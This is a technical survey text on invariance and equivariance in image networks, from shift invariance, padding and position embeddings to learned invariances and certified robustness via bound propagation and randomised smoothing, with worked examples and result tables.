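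To fix this, Zhang computes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and only then discards every second value. The two outputs become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which have the same average. On ImageNet, the strongest blur made a ResNet-50 give the same answer to two shifted copies of an image 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur.

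Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often shifting an image by one pixel changes a network's answer. When they shrank photographs to about 100 pixels and placed them on a black background, the shift changed some networks' answers almost 30 per cent of the time. With ordinary crops, it changed the answers of three common CNNs 5 to 14 per cent of the time. One of the networks subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its design guarantees the same answer for only one in 3,600 shifts.

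These networks had trained on randomly shifted crops, which greatly improve accuracy on ImageNet. One-pixel shifts almost never changed their predictions for photographs that closely resembled the training images, but still often did for unusual ones. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to photographers' habit of framing a subject in the same way. Nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face.

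Blurring doesn't fully solve the problem either, because non-linear steps follow it. In another of their examples, a single bright pixel, after blurring and subsampling, gives 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on its position. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step passes on only values above 5, the sums become 0 and 6. The predictions of networks with Zhang's blur still changed about 15 per cent of the time on the shrunken photographs. A small CNN without any subsampling was perfectly invariant and equally accurate, but omitting subsampling takes too much computation for large images.

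Another option is to choose which values to keep based on the values themselves. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) compares the possible subsamples and keeps the one with the largest norm. In Zhang's example, it would choose 1, 1, 1, 1 whether or not the row had moved. This guarantees invariance to shifts that wrap around, but real cameras don't produce those. When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side.

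In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested realistic shifts of this kind. For each photograph, they used a network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the match. The match changed for 38 per cent of photographs with DINOv2 and 43 per cent with OpenCLIP, both large models trained on huge image collections. It still changed for about 10 per cent with a network designed for perfect invariance to wrap-around shifts. Class labels were more stable, changing for only about 7 per cent of photographs with DINOv2.

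Their remedy needs no retraining. A simple formula scores every possible crop of the photograph, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. A slightly shifted photograph contains nearly all the same crops, so the same one usually scores highest. The remedy reduced DINOv2's changed matches from 38 to 5 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 84.1 to 82.4 per cent.

### How the border gives position away

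The edge of the image can also give a CNN information about where an object is. Suppose a filter copies the value of each pixel's right-hand neighbour, and the software fills in zeros beyond the edge. The row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, but the row 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 becomes all zeros because the bright pixel moves off the left end. Global max pooling then gives 1 for the first row and 0 for the second, so the output shows which end the bright pixel was at.

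*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that a network with one convolutional layer and global pooling can use this effect to tell perfectly whether a patch is in the top left or bottom right corner. Deeper networks can do it far from the edge. A ResNet-18 could still locate an object 128 pixels from the nearest border, and every pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of a border.

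The team then tested whether networks use position when they shouldn't. The networks had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, the blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when red was on the right. One test set kept this pattern and the other reversed it.

| Treatment of the border | Same pattern | Reversed pattern |
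|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the first two treatments, the networks learned the height of the blocks instead of their order. Wrap-around padding prevented this but brought in misleading content from the opposite side of the image. The last treatment adds enough zeros for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, so no response is lost at the edge.

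With 50 training images per class, wider padding raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 per cent, but it made little difference with the full dataset. It also made training take 15 per cent longer. Combining wider padding with Zhang's blur made ResNets more consistent under shifts than either change alone, as one would expect if subsampling and borders are separate causes of inconsistency.

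Transformers with rotary embeddings use the border too. Rotary embeddings encode only the distance between patches, yet Mannes and colleagues could read a patch's row and column from the network's features with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy at the image's edge, compared with only 14 to 56 per cent in the interior.

### Measuring reliance on position

Kayhan and van Gemert add that a network should use position if it really distinguishes the classes. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, by Bruintjes and van Gemert, examines how much a trained transformer relies on position and whether that reliance suits the dataset. Their measure, Position-SHAP, extends SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from its inputs. SHAP replaces some inputs with typical values and records how the output changes.

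This doesn't work directly for position embeddings, because they are the same for every image and replacing them with their average over images changes nothing. Bruintjes and van Gemert therefore shuffle the embeddings among the patches. If φ_P is the resulting contribution of the embeddings and φ_I that of the image, then

Position-SHAP = φ_P / (φ_P + φ_I)

For example, contributions of 0.2 and 0.6 give a score of 0.25. A model's score is the average over the test images it classifies correctly.

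To check the measure, the team placed small photographs in the corners of a larger frame, with some classes always in the same corner and others in a random one. As expected, the classes with a fixed corner scored higher on average. The other classes didn't score zero, since a transformer also needs position embeddings to identify neighbouring patches.

The main drawback of Position-SHAP is that it is slow. Scoring a test set took more than 11 hours, though the network can classify the same set in eight seconds. The team admits that it is currently faster to train several networks with different position embeddings and compare them. Position-SHAP also describes what one model has learned, whereas the classifier test for symmetry bias describes the dataset itself.

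### Matching the design to the dataset

The team trained small transformers from scratch on five datasets that differ in how much position matters. EuroSAT contains satellite images, where a river or road can be anywhere. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the label is the middle digit, so a network that ignored position couldn't pick out the right digit. The other three contain ordinary photographs, whose subjects are often in the centre.

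The tuned settings for EuroSAT had no position embeddings, averaged over the patches and included augmentation that moves or distorts the image. The settings for the other datasets had position embeddings and a class token, without such augmentation.

| Dataset | Default | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 76.2% |
| Flowers-102 | 12.9% | 60.7% |
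| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 79.1% | 72.4% |

Matching the design to the dataset helped when it was clear whether position mattered. It was a poor guide for ordinary photographs, where the same settings made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy on Imagenette by 6.7 points. The huge gain on Flowers-102 is weak evidence about position, because the default augmentation had almost stopped the network from learning.

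The tuned settings change several things at once, but other runs help to separate their effects. With position embeddings, averaging and no position-changing augmentation, accuracy was 94.9 per cent on SVHN and 75.7 per cent on Imagenette. Dropping the augmentation therefore probably accounts for the whole gain on SVHN and about half the loss on Imagenette, and the class token probably accounts for the other half. Augmentation also adds variety to a small training set, which may be why accuracy on Imagenette fell without it.

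### Learning how much position to use

Auto-PE lets the network adjust the strength of the position embeddings during training. It multiplies all of them by a single learned weight γ before adding them to the patches:

input for patch i = patch features + γ × position embedding i

The weight γ starts at 0.5. If it falls to 0, the network loses its position information, and if it grows, position has more influence. An ordinary transformer could also reduce the effect of position by shrinking every number in its position embeddings, but learning one weight is easier than learning thousands. With rotary embeddings, each attention layer has its own γ, which multiplies the rotation angles.

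| Dataset | Absolute | Absolute + Auto-PE | Rotary | Rotary + Auto-PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 90.7% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| SVHN | 94.9% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 77.2% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| Flowers-102 | 58.6% | 59.2% | 58.8% | 57.7% |
| Imagenette | 75.7% | 76.5% | 77.3% | 77.7% |

With absolute embeddings, Auto-PE clearly helped only on EuroSAT, where the network needed to unlearn position. That gain may be slightly overstated, because the team chose the starting value and learning rate of γ using the test sets of EuroSAT and Flowers-102. Switching from absolute to rotary embeddings improved results on EuroSAT, SVHN and CIFAR-10 more than Auto-PE did. The switch barely changed the Position-SHAP scores, so rotary embeddings seem to help by making position easier to use rather than by making the network rely on it more.

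## Can the right invariances be learned from the data?

A network can't learn useful invariances just by fitting its training data, because an invariance only restricts the functions the network can represent. An unrestricted network can always fit the training set at least as well, even if the invariance would improve accuracy on new images.

A developer can instead compare invariances on held-out validation images, but this can take too many training runs. Five possible strengths for each of six transformations give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, each needing its own run. The validation images also usually share the training set's bias. Several methods avoid searching through combinations by learning the invariances while the network trains.

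### Augerino rewards a wider range

In *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) introduced Augerino, which trains a network on randomly transformed copies of its images and learns how strong the transformations should be. For rotation, the strength is a single number θ, and the method turns each copy by a random angle between −θ and θ. Training minimises

average over random copies of ℓ(f(gx)) − λθ²

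where g is the random transformation, ℓ is the usual training loss and λ sets how strongly the method rewards a wider range. To make θ adjustable by gradient descent, the method writes the angle as εθ and draws ε evenly from −1 to 1. A small change in θ then changes every copy smoothly. With several transformations, each has its own range, and θ² becomes the sum of their squares.

One test used pictures of two video game characters, Mario and Iggy. The label gave the character and whether it was upright or upside down. Every figure was within 45° of one of these two positions, so turning it by up to 45° more never changed the label. Larger turns make some upright figures look like upside-down ones. The table shows the lowest loss an ideal network could reach if both positions were equally common and the tilts were evenly spread. The table uses λ = 0.01, and θ in the reward is in radians.

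| Range θ | Lowest possible loss | Reward | Loss minus reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.006 | −0.006 |
| 60° | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| 90° | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

The loss is the same for ranges of 0° and 45°, so even a small reward widens the range. Beyond 45° the loss soon outgrows the reward, and the best range is about 46°. With λ = 0.1, this local minimum moves to between 53° and 54°, but a range of 180° gives an even lower total, −0.29, because the reward outweighs the loss from ignoring orientation completely.

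Benton and colleagues found that the learned range came close to 45° whether it started too wide or too narrow. When the task was to predict the angle of a rotated face, the range shrank to less than 0.2°, as it should.

On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8 per cent accuracy when trained with four transformed copies of each image, compared with 92.6 per cent for standard augmentation and 90.6 per cent for no augmentation. With one copy it reached only 92.2 per cent, so its advantage over standard augmentation depended on the extra copies.

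Augerino also averages its predictions over several transformed copies when it classifies a new image. This doesn't guarantee invariance if the range of transformations is limited. For example, if the range is ±45°, the average for an upright image covers angles from −45° to 45°. If the image is first turned by 45°, the average covers 0° to 90° instead, and the answer may differ. The network is approximately invariant only because it has learned to give the same answer across the range.

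### Where Augerino fails

In *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022) found that λ mattered more than Benton and colleagues had reported. On digits rotated by limited angles, Augerino had difficulty learning the correct range of angles, and the result depended on λ. Choosing λ may therefore require a validation set, which Augerino was meant to make unnecessary.

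Augerino also depends on how the designer represents the range. Suppose the program stores 1/θ instead of θ. A range of 0.79 radians (45°) is stored as 1.27. Rewarding larger stored values might raise this to 2, which is a range of only 0.5 radians (29°), so the reward makes the network less invariant. Immer and colleagues confirmed this failure on rotated digits. It is easy to avoid for angles, but harder for transformations whose parameters have no obvious meaning.

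ImageNet is probably harder for Augerino than the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The method learns one range of transformations for the whole dataset, but Bouchacourt and colleagues found that the most useful transformations differ between ImageNet classes. A single range has to be narrow enough for the most sensitive classes, or the model will make errors on them. Every extra copy of an image also adds computation to training.

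### Why the marginal likelihood can favour an invariance

Bayesian model selection replaces the reward with a different measure of fit. Ordinary training looks for the single set of weights that fits best. The marginal likelihood averages the fit over all the weights that the model considered possible before it saw any data:

p(D | η) = ∫ p(D | w, η) p(w | η) dw

Here D is the training data, w the weights and η the strengths of the invariances. An invariant model can produce fewer different sets of labels than a flexible model, so it gives each one it can produce a higher probability.

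Suppose there are two labels, "mug" and "bowl". One model labels each picture independently at random. The other also chooses labels at random, but gives all four quarter-turns of a picture the same label. The table shows the probability that each model produces the correct labels.

| Training pictures | Independent model | Invariant model |
|---|---|---|
| Four poses, all labelled "mug" | 1/16 | 1/2 |
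| Four poses, one labelled "bowl" | 1/16 | 0 |
| One upright pose, labelled "mug" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, both models can fit the data perfectly, but the invariant model's marginal likelihood is eight times higher. In the second row, the marginal likelihood rules out the invariance.

In *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning*, Schwöbel, Ober and colleagues (2022) fitted two curves to a few points, one of them constrained to be symmetric about zero. The unconstrained curve had the lower training error (0.047 against 0.100) but the higher test error (0.572 against 0.235). The marginal likelihood was about 2.6 times as high for the symmetric curve (a log value of −12.2 against −13.16), so choosing the curve with the higher marginal likelihood would correctly select the symmetric one.

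Unlike Augerino's reward, the marginal likelihood doesn't depend on whether the program stores θ or 1/θ. Schwöbel and colleagues tried both on randomly rotated digits and learned ranges of 2.8 and 2.7 radians, both close to a half-turn in each direction.

### Making the calculation possible in deep networks

The integral covers every possible setting of the weights, which makes it impossible to calculate exactly for a deep network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with the volume under a bell-shaped peak around the trained weights w*:

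log p(D | η) ≈ log p(D, w* | η) − ½ log |H / 2π|

The first term measures how well the trained weights fit the data and how plausible they were beforehand. H describes how sharply the peak curves, and |·| is the determinant, which combines the curvatures in all directions. If the peak curves 25 times as sharply in one direction, it is a fifth as wide in that direction, and the log marginal likelihood falls by 1.6. The approximation therefore favours models that fit well across a wide range of weights.

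H has an entry for every pair of weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has 10¹² entries. Immer and colleagues approximate this part with two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which have two million entries in total. Storing all the intermediate steps for computing the gradient for η would have taken terabytes of memory, so they also found a way to compute it from small batches of images.

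They compared their method with Augerino and with a network that learned no invariances, using a ResNet on five versions of CIFAR-10.

| Version of CIFAR-10 | No learned invariance | Augerino | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| Rotated by any angle | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| Rotated by limited angles | 59.9% | 74.8% | 77.7% |
| Shifted | 69.7% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
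| Resized | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.0% |

The marginal likelihood gave the best result on every version. With a larger network, it raised accuracy on the original photographs from 85.2 to 92.0 per cent, while Augerino reached 87.7. The comparison didn't include hand-chosen crops and flips, so it doesn't show whether the method would help a developer who already knows good augmentations.

A higher score doesn't always mean that the method found the right invariance. On the resized photographs, it sometimes learned to ignore shifts instead of size. The photographs had been resized equally in height and width, but the method drew its horizontal and vertical stretches independently, so it couldn't represent this change.

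The method is also slower than Augerino, and it needs more computation as the number of classes and transformed copies grows. *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels* (2023), by Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, reduces part of this computation by estimating the gradient for η from a batch of images instead of a pass through the whole dataset. This change made this kind of optimisation up to 25 times faster.

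### Why the last layer isn't enough

Schwöbel and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating the marginal likelihood for the last layer only. They replaced that layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose marginal likelihood is much easier to approximate well. Accuracy on randomly rotated digits rose from 94.3 per cent for the ordinary network to 99.0 per cent. Learning the rotation range helped less on the tumour images in PatchCamelyon, raising accuracy from 80.2 to 81.7 per cent.

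On CIFAR-10, the method couldn't learn useful invariances. When all the layers trained together, the earlier ones overfitted and gave every training image of a class nearly the same features, whatever its orientation, so making the last layer rotation-invariant had no benefit.

On the simpler datasets, the team solved this by alternating between training the earlier layers and the last one. That failed on CIFAR-10 because the larger network first had to adapt to the transformations. When the team pretrained it with almost no transformations, accuracy was highest with very weak transformations and dropped quickly as they became stronger. When the team pretrained it at the same strength the last layer would use, stronger transformations no longer caused a steep drop. The earlier layers and the invariance therefore have to change together, and a marginal likelihood for the last layer alone doesn't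 stop the earlier layers from overfitting.

### Layers that keep only part of a symmetry

A network doesn't need the same amount of symmetry in every layer. Early layers can treat edges alike at every angle, while later ones use orientation to separate a 6 from a 9. Partially equivariant networks learn how much symmetry to keep. The thesis *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (Romero, 2024) includes work on learning full and partial equivariances from data.

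One way to relax an equivariant layer is to add an ordinary layer beside it:

output = β × equivariant layer + α × ordinary layer

If α is 0, the symmetry is exact, and as α grows, the layer can depart further from it. Auto-PE applies a similar idea to the order of image patches by learning the strength of a transformer's position embeddings.

Another approach splits a filter's weights into a symmetric part and a remainder, then penalizes the remainder during training. This moves the filter towards symmetry without forcing it to be exactly symmetric. For example, if a two-pixel filter has weights 3 and 1, averaging it with its mirror image, 1 and 3, gives the symmetric part, 2 and 2, and leaves a remainder of 1 and −1. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work by Berndt and Stühmer that uses a projection of this kind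 to encourage equivariance.

Approximate symmetry can also take much less computation than exact symmetry. Making any network exactly invariant to the order of ten image parts by averaging requires running it on all 3,628,800 orders. Averaging over 100 random orders makes it only approximately invariant, but the typical error is a tenth of the spread between the individual outputs, however many orders there are.

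### Relaxing for the data or for training

Researchers relax symmetry constraints for two reasons. Sometimes the data don't have the exact symmetry, so the finished network needs the freedom to break it. In other cases the symmetry is exact, but strict constraints seem to make good weights harder to find during training. For these cases, a 2024 method uses a parameter α to control how far the network can depart from equivariance. It raises α from 0 to 1 during training and then returns it to 0, so the finished network is exactly equivariant. A 2025 method adjusts α automatically, but the developer still has to set the target indirectly.

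Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues designed a method for both purposes. It adjusts α separately in each layer, using a running average h that measures how asymmetric the layer's data are. For mirroring, the method computes a learned score r for each layer input z and its correct answer y, and subtracts the score of the mirrored pair:

h = average of r(z, y) − r(mirrored z, mirrored y)

Suppose a pair scores 0.8 and its mirror image 0.2. If both are equally common, the differences of 0.6 and −0.6 cancel, so h is 0 and the layer becomes exactly equivariant. If the first makes up 75 per cent of the data, h is 0.3, so α can stay above zero. The team proves that the final α can't exceed a bound set by the distance between the layer's data and a symmetrised version of them.

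They tested the method on the 3D shapes in ModelNet40, starting from a network with exact rotation equivariance.

| Network | Rotated shapes | Aligned shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 68% | 68% |
| Relaxed on a schedule | 72% | 67% |
| Ordinary layers added | 77% | 89% |
| Adjusted layer by layer | 80% | 90% |

On rotated shapes, orientation carries no information, so the gain from 68 to 80 per cent probably comes from easier training, perhaps helped by the extra weights. On aligned shapes, the networks that could break the symmetry gained more than 20 points, while the one relaxed on a schedule gained nothing. The large gain therefore comes from using the alignment and will last only while the shapes stay aligned. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated the test shapes in this dataset, their ordinary network lost most of its accuracy.

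### When the data show only one pose

The main objection to learning invariances is that biased data will teach the network the wrong ones. For example, if every mug in the training set is upright, the network may not learn the rotation invariance it needs to recognize mugs lying on their sides. How serious this problem is depends on the method.

Per-layer adjustment is the most susceptible to this problem. Upright mugs differ from their rotated copies, so the method allows each layer to break the symmetry, even if orientation doesn't help predict the label. The bound on α, much like the tests for symmetry bias, measures a bias in the data. It doesn't show whether the bias will persist.

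The marginal likelihood may not differ between the options, as in the last row of the mug and bowl table. In real networks, the learned invariance also depends on the amount of data. On ordinary handwritten digits, Schwöbel and colleagues' method learned a wider range of rotations from small training sets than from large ones, although the digits came from the same source. The learned range thus reflects both which rotations preserve the label and how much the augmentation helps with a given amount of data.

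The range of rotations that Augerino learns depends less on the poses in the data. A large network can usually fit rotated copies of the mugs too, so widening the range barely raises the training loss, and the training objective rewards a wider range. The range stops growing when the rotated copies start to resemble another class.

All these methods can fail if an object's pose happens to predict its label. For example, if a photographer placed every mug upright and every bowl upside down, orientation would separate the two classes perfectly, and nothing in the training set would show that this was an accident.

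### Assuming an invariance unless the data contradict it

In *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) make invariance the default instead of requiring evidence for it, as is usual. The designer lists the transformation groups that might matter, and the network must be invariant to each one unless the training data contradict that invariance. If every mug in the training data is upright, the network becomes invariant to rotation because the data contain no evidence against it.

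Variation missing from a dataset can count as evidence for an invariance under an assumption called economical sampling. The assumption is that people collecting data try to vary whatever affects the label and don't bother to vary the rest. If a dataset contains many kinds of mug but only one orientation, its collectors probably thought orientation was irrelevant to the label.

The method splits each filter into invariant and non-invariant parts, as in the example with the weights 3 and 1. When there are several groups, it ranks the parts by how many of the groups they are invariant to. A penalty discourages the network from using the less invariant parts unless they clearly improve its fit. Mouli and Ribeiro set the penalty's strength to the largest value that keeps validation accuracy within 5 per cent of the best.

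They tested this on handwritten 3s and 4s with three possible changes: quarter-turns, vertical flips and swapped colour channels. The networks had to name the digit and any change that counted as part of the label. Each irrelevant change was fixed in one state, such as upright, in the training images but varied at random in the test images.

| Irrelevant changes | Ordinary CNN | Invariant to all three | Mouli and Ribeiro's method |
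|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 16.0% | 94.5% |
| Rotation and flipping | 54.9% | 32.1% | 95.8% |
| All three | 49.5% | 97.2% | 94.9% |

The ordinary CNN did well only when every change mattered, and the fully invariant network did well only when no change mattered. Mouli and Ribeiro's method did well in all three cases without seeing the irrelevant changes in training. With all ten digits, its accuracy was 90.9, 62.7 and 65.0 per cent. Even the fully invariant network reached only 68.5 per cent in the last case, probably because several digits look alike after a turn or flip, which limits how accurate any method can be.

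Their follow-up from 2022, *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-invariant Classification in OOD Tasks*, extends the idea beyond groups. (OOD, or "out of distribution", means that the test data differ from the training data.) The method looks for the simplest causal explanation of the labels and breaks a symmetry only if this explanation requires it. Under certain conditions, the resulting classifier does equally well on the training and test distributions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a swinging pendulum example in which the prediction should not depend on the initial potential energy. It also points out that someone still has to specify the possible transformations.

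### When that assumption fails

An invariance learned from data can be wrong if the collectors left out a change that affects the label. Suppose a developer wants to detect pedestrians who have fallen, but nearly all the training pictures show people standing. The data contain little evidence against rotation invariance, so the method may impose it, leaving the classifier unable to tell fallen pedestrians from standing ones. A network without this constraint might also fail on fallen pedestrians, but it could still learn the difference from later examples.

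The method also misses a correct invariance when the data happen to contradict it. If the mugs in the data are all upright and the bowls all upside down, orientation improves the fit, so the network keeps using it. Economical sampling doesn't help, because the collectors did vary the orientation, but only together with the label.

A third problem arises when the order of two transformations matters. Mouli and Ribeiro trained a network to recognise an image's orientation and made it exactly invariant to horizontal shifts. It got every training image right, but only 75 per cent of the test images, which had been shifted horizontally before they were rotated. After a quarter-turn, a horizontal shift becomes a vertical one, to which the network was not invariant. The method's guarantee therefore holds only if the irrelevant transformations form a normal subgroup, which means that applying a relevant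 change, then an irrelevant one, and then undoing the first always leaves an irrelevant change. When rotation matters, horizontal and vertical shifts together meet this condition, but horizontal shifts alone don't.

Rare cases are a problem even when the data do contradict the invariance. If orientation decides the label in 3 per cent of the images, ignoring it lowers accuracy by at most about 3 points. That is within the method's tolerance of 5 per cent, so the method can still choose rotation invariance. A few pictures of fallen pedestrians in a large training set would therefore not be enough. The developer would have to add many more, give them extra weight or remove rotation from the list of candidate invariances.

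## What does a proof of invariance guarantee?

A network trained to have an invariance can still fail on particular images. Verification methods try to prove that it won't fail on given images under a given range of changes. The value of such a proof depends on its specification, the exact property it covers.

### The usual specification

For an image x with the correct label y, the usual specification is

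f(T_θ x) = y for every θ from θ_min to θ_max

where θ is the amount of the change, such as an angle. For one photograph of a mug, it might state that the network answers "mug" at every angle from −10° to 10°. The developer chooses:

- the images
- the transformation, including how the software blends pixels and fills empty corners
- the range
- the label, which the specification assumes is the same across the whole range

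A proof of invariance doesn't show that the range of rotations was chosen well. If the range for a 6 included a half-turn, the proof would show that the network calls a 9 a 6.

The specification covers one image at a time, whereas strict invariance holds for every image. Unlike invariance, it also requires the answer to be correct. Researchers attempt the proof for a set of test images and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly across the range. If the network gets 90 of 100 images right and the proof succeeds for 70 of those 90, the certified accuracy is 70 per cent. For the other 20 correctly classified images, some angle may change the answer, or the method may be too imprecise to find a proof.

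A certificate for an upright test image covers rotated versions of that image. In use, however, the camera may deliver a picture that is already rotated, and the upright original is unavailable. Proving that the answer is stable around the received picture isn't enough, because rotating it back doesn't restore the original pixels exactly. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore distinguish two guarantees. A distributional guarantee uses the share of test images that pass to estimate the share of similar images that would. An individual guarantee covers the picture just received. Their method for individual guarantees computes a set containing every original that could have produced the picture, which is slow and gives weaker certificates. For rotation, most of the methods below provide only a distributional guarantee.

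### Testing angles and proving a range

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that even if a developer tests a million angles between 0° and 90°, the network could be right at 30° and at 30.00009° but wrong somewhere in between. But there are only finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so testing them all is a proof.

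Tests are still useful alongside proofs, since the true worst-case accuracy on a set of images lies between the two results. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, certified a classifier as correct on 63.6 per cent of a sample of CIFAR-10 photographs for rotations of up to 30° either way. When they searched for angles that fooled it, the classifier stayed correct on 69.2 per cent.

### Bound propagation

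Bound propagation calculates bounds on the values each part of a network can take when the angle varies over a range. Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, puts the transformation in front of the network as extra layers, so the photograph is fixed and the angle is the input. A program called a verifier then computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score.

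Suppose a bright pixel moves right by θ pixels, where θ is between 0 and 1. Interpolation, which estimates values between grid points, gives the original pixel a brightness of 1 − θ and the pixel to its right a brightness of θ. A tiny network adds the two and outputs "cup" if the sum is above 0.5. The sum is always 1, so the output never changes. But a verifier that stores only a range for each pixel records 0 to 1 for both, computes a range of 0 to 2 for the sum, and can't prove that the output stays the same.

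Splitting the range of θ into quarters solves this. For θ between 0 and 0.25, the old place has a brightness of at least 0.75, so the sum is at least 0.75. The other three quarters give the same bound, so the proof succeeds. Alternatively, the verifier can store each pixel as a formula in θ, and then θ cancels out of the sum.

Certifying a network against real rotations requires splitting the range of angles into many small parts. For a small CIFAR-10 network, Mohapatra and colleagues certified an average of only 0.008° without splitting. With intervals of half a degree, each divided into 100 parts, they reached 10.65°. This was still far below 30.81°, the average angle at which a search first found errors. Hue shifts were easier to certify because they can be written exactly as one simple network layer. The certified hue shift was about 108°, and the search found errors at about 118°. These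 averages are for a switch to one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to rule out than a switch to any wrong class.

DeepG, introduced by Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoids adding up the imprecision of every step in a rotation. It encloses the final value of each pixel between two straight lines. To find the lower line, it

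1. computes the pixel's value at some sampled angles and fits a line below those values
2. uses a limit on how fast the value can change to bound how far it falls below the line between the samples
3. lowers the line by that amount.

In their example, the angle φ goes from 0 to 0.79 radians (45°), and one pixel has these values:

| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
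| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 1.07 − 0.90φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The line in the last row fits the samples, but it gives 1.07 at φ = 0, and no pixel can be brighter than 1. The second step shows that the line is at most 0.10 too high. Lowering it by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which never exceeds the pixel's value at any angle, so the verifier can safely carry it through the network.

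### Randomised smoothing

Large networks are often too complex for tight bounds. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers, but it certifies a new classifier built from the network:

1. Draw many random values of θ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Transform the image by each value and classify every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Calculate from the vote how far the original image could change before another answer might win.

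Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up. If the parameter is additive, meaning that a change by β followed by a change by γ equals a single change by β + γ, then Fischer and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same for every change up to

σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard Gaussian lies. With σ = 0.2, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.1 × 2.56, or about 0.26. For brightness, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the vote can't change if every pixel becomes up to 0.26 brighter or darker. (The calculation ignores clipping at black and white.)

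The formula comes from the worst case, in which the network answers "cup" for every brightness change below some cut-off and "bowl" for every change above it. If "cup" has 90 per cent of the vote, the cut-off is 1.28σ above the centre of the bell curve. Brightening the photograph moves the centre towards the cut-off. After a shift of 1.28σ, or 0.26, the centre reaches the cut-off and the vote is tied.

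### Why rotation and scaling are harder

Rotation isn't additive on a pixel grid. Li and colleagues show that two turns of 15° give a slightly different picture from one turn of 30°, because the software blends neighbouring pixels each time. The same thing happens when a row moves by half a pixel twice:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Half a pixel to the right | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
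| Another half | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| One whole pixel in a single step | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

The last two rows should be equal for the formula to apply. Fischer and colleagues bound the difference between such pictures and add a second layer of smoothing, with random pixel noise, to make the classifier insensitive to that difference.

Li and colleagues use only pixel noise for rotation and scaling. They rotate the image to several hundred closely spaced angles and certify each rotated copy against any pixel change up to a distance R. Then they calculate M, the largest distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of these copies. If M is smaller than R, the certificates cover every angle. M doesn't depend on the network, so they can calculate it once for a test set and reuse it.

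Some changes, such as pixelation, have no convenient formula. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) train a second network to approximate such a change and certify the classifier against the approximation. The certificate extends to the real change only if the approximation is accurate enough, so they also bound the effect of the approximation error.

### What smoothing leaves to chance

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, since that would require infinitely many copies. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates mean for security, describes the usual solution of estimating the probabilities from random samples and using confidence bounds. Researchers typically accept a 0.1 per cent risk that a certificate is wrong, so one false certificate among 1,000 certified images would be unsurprising. The DeepG and Semantify-NN certificates don't carry this risk.

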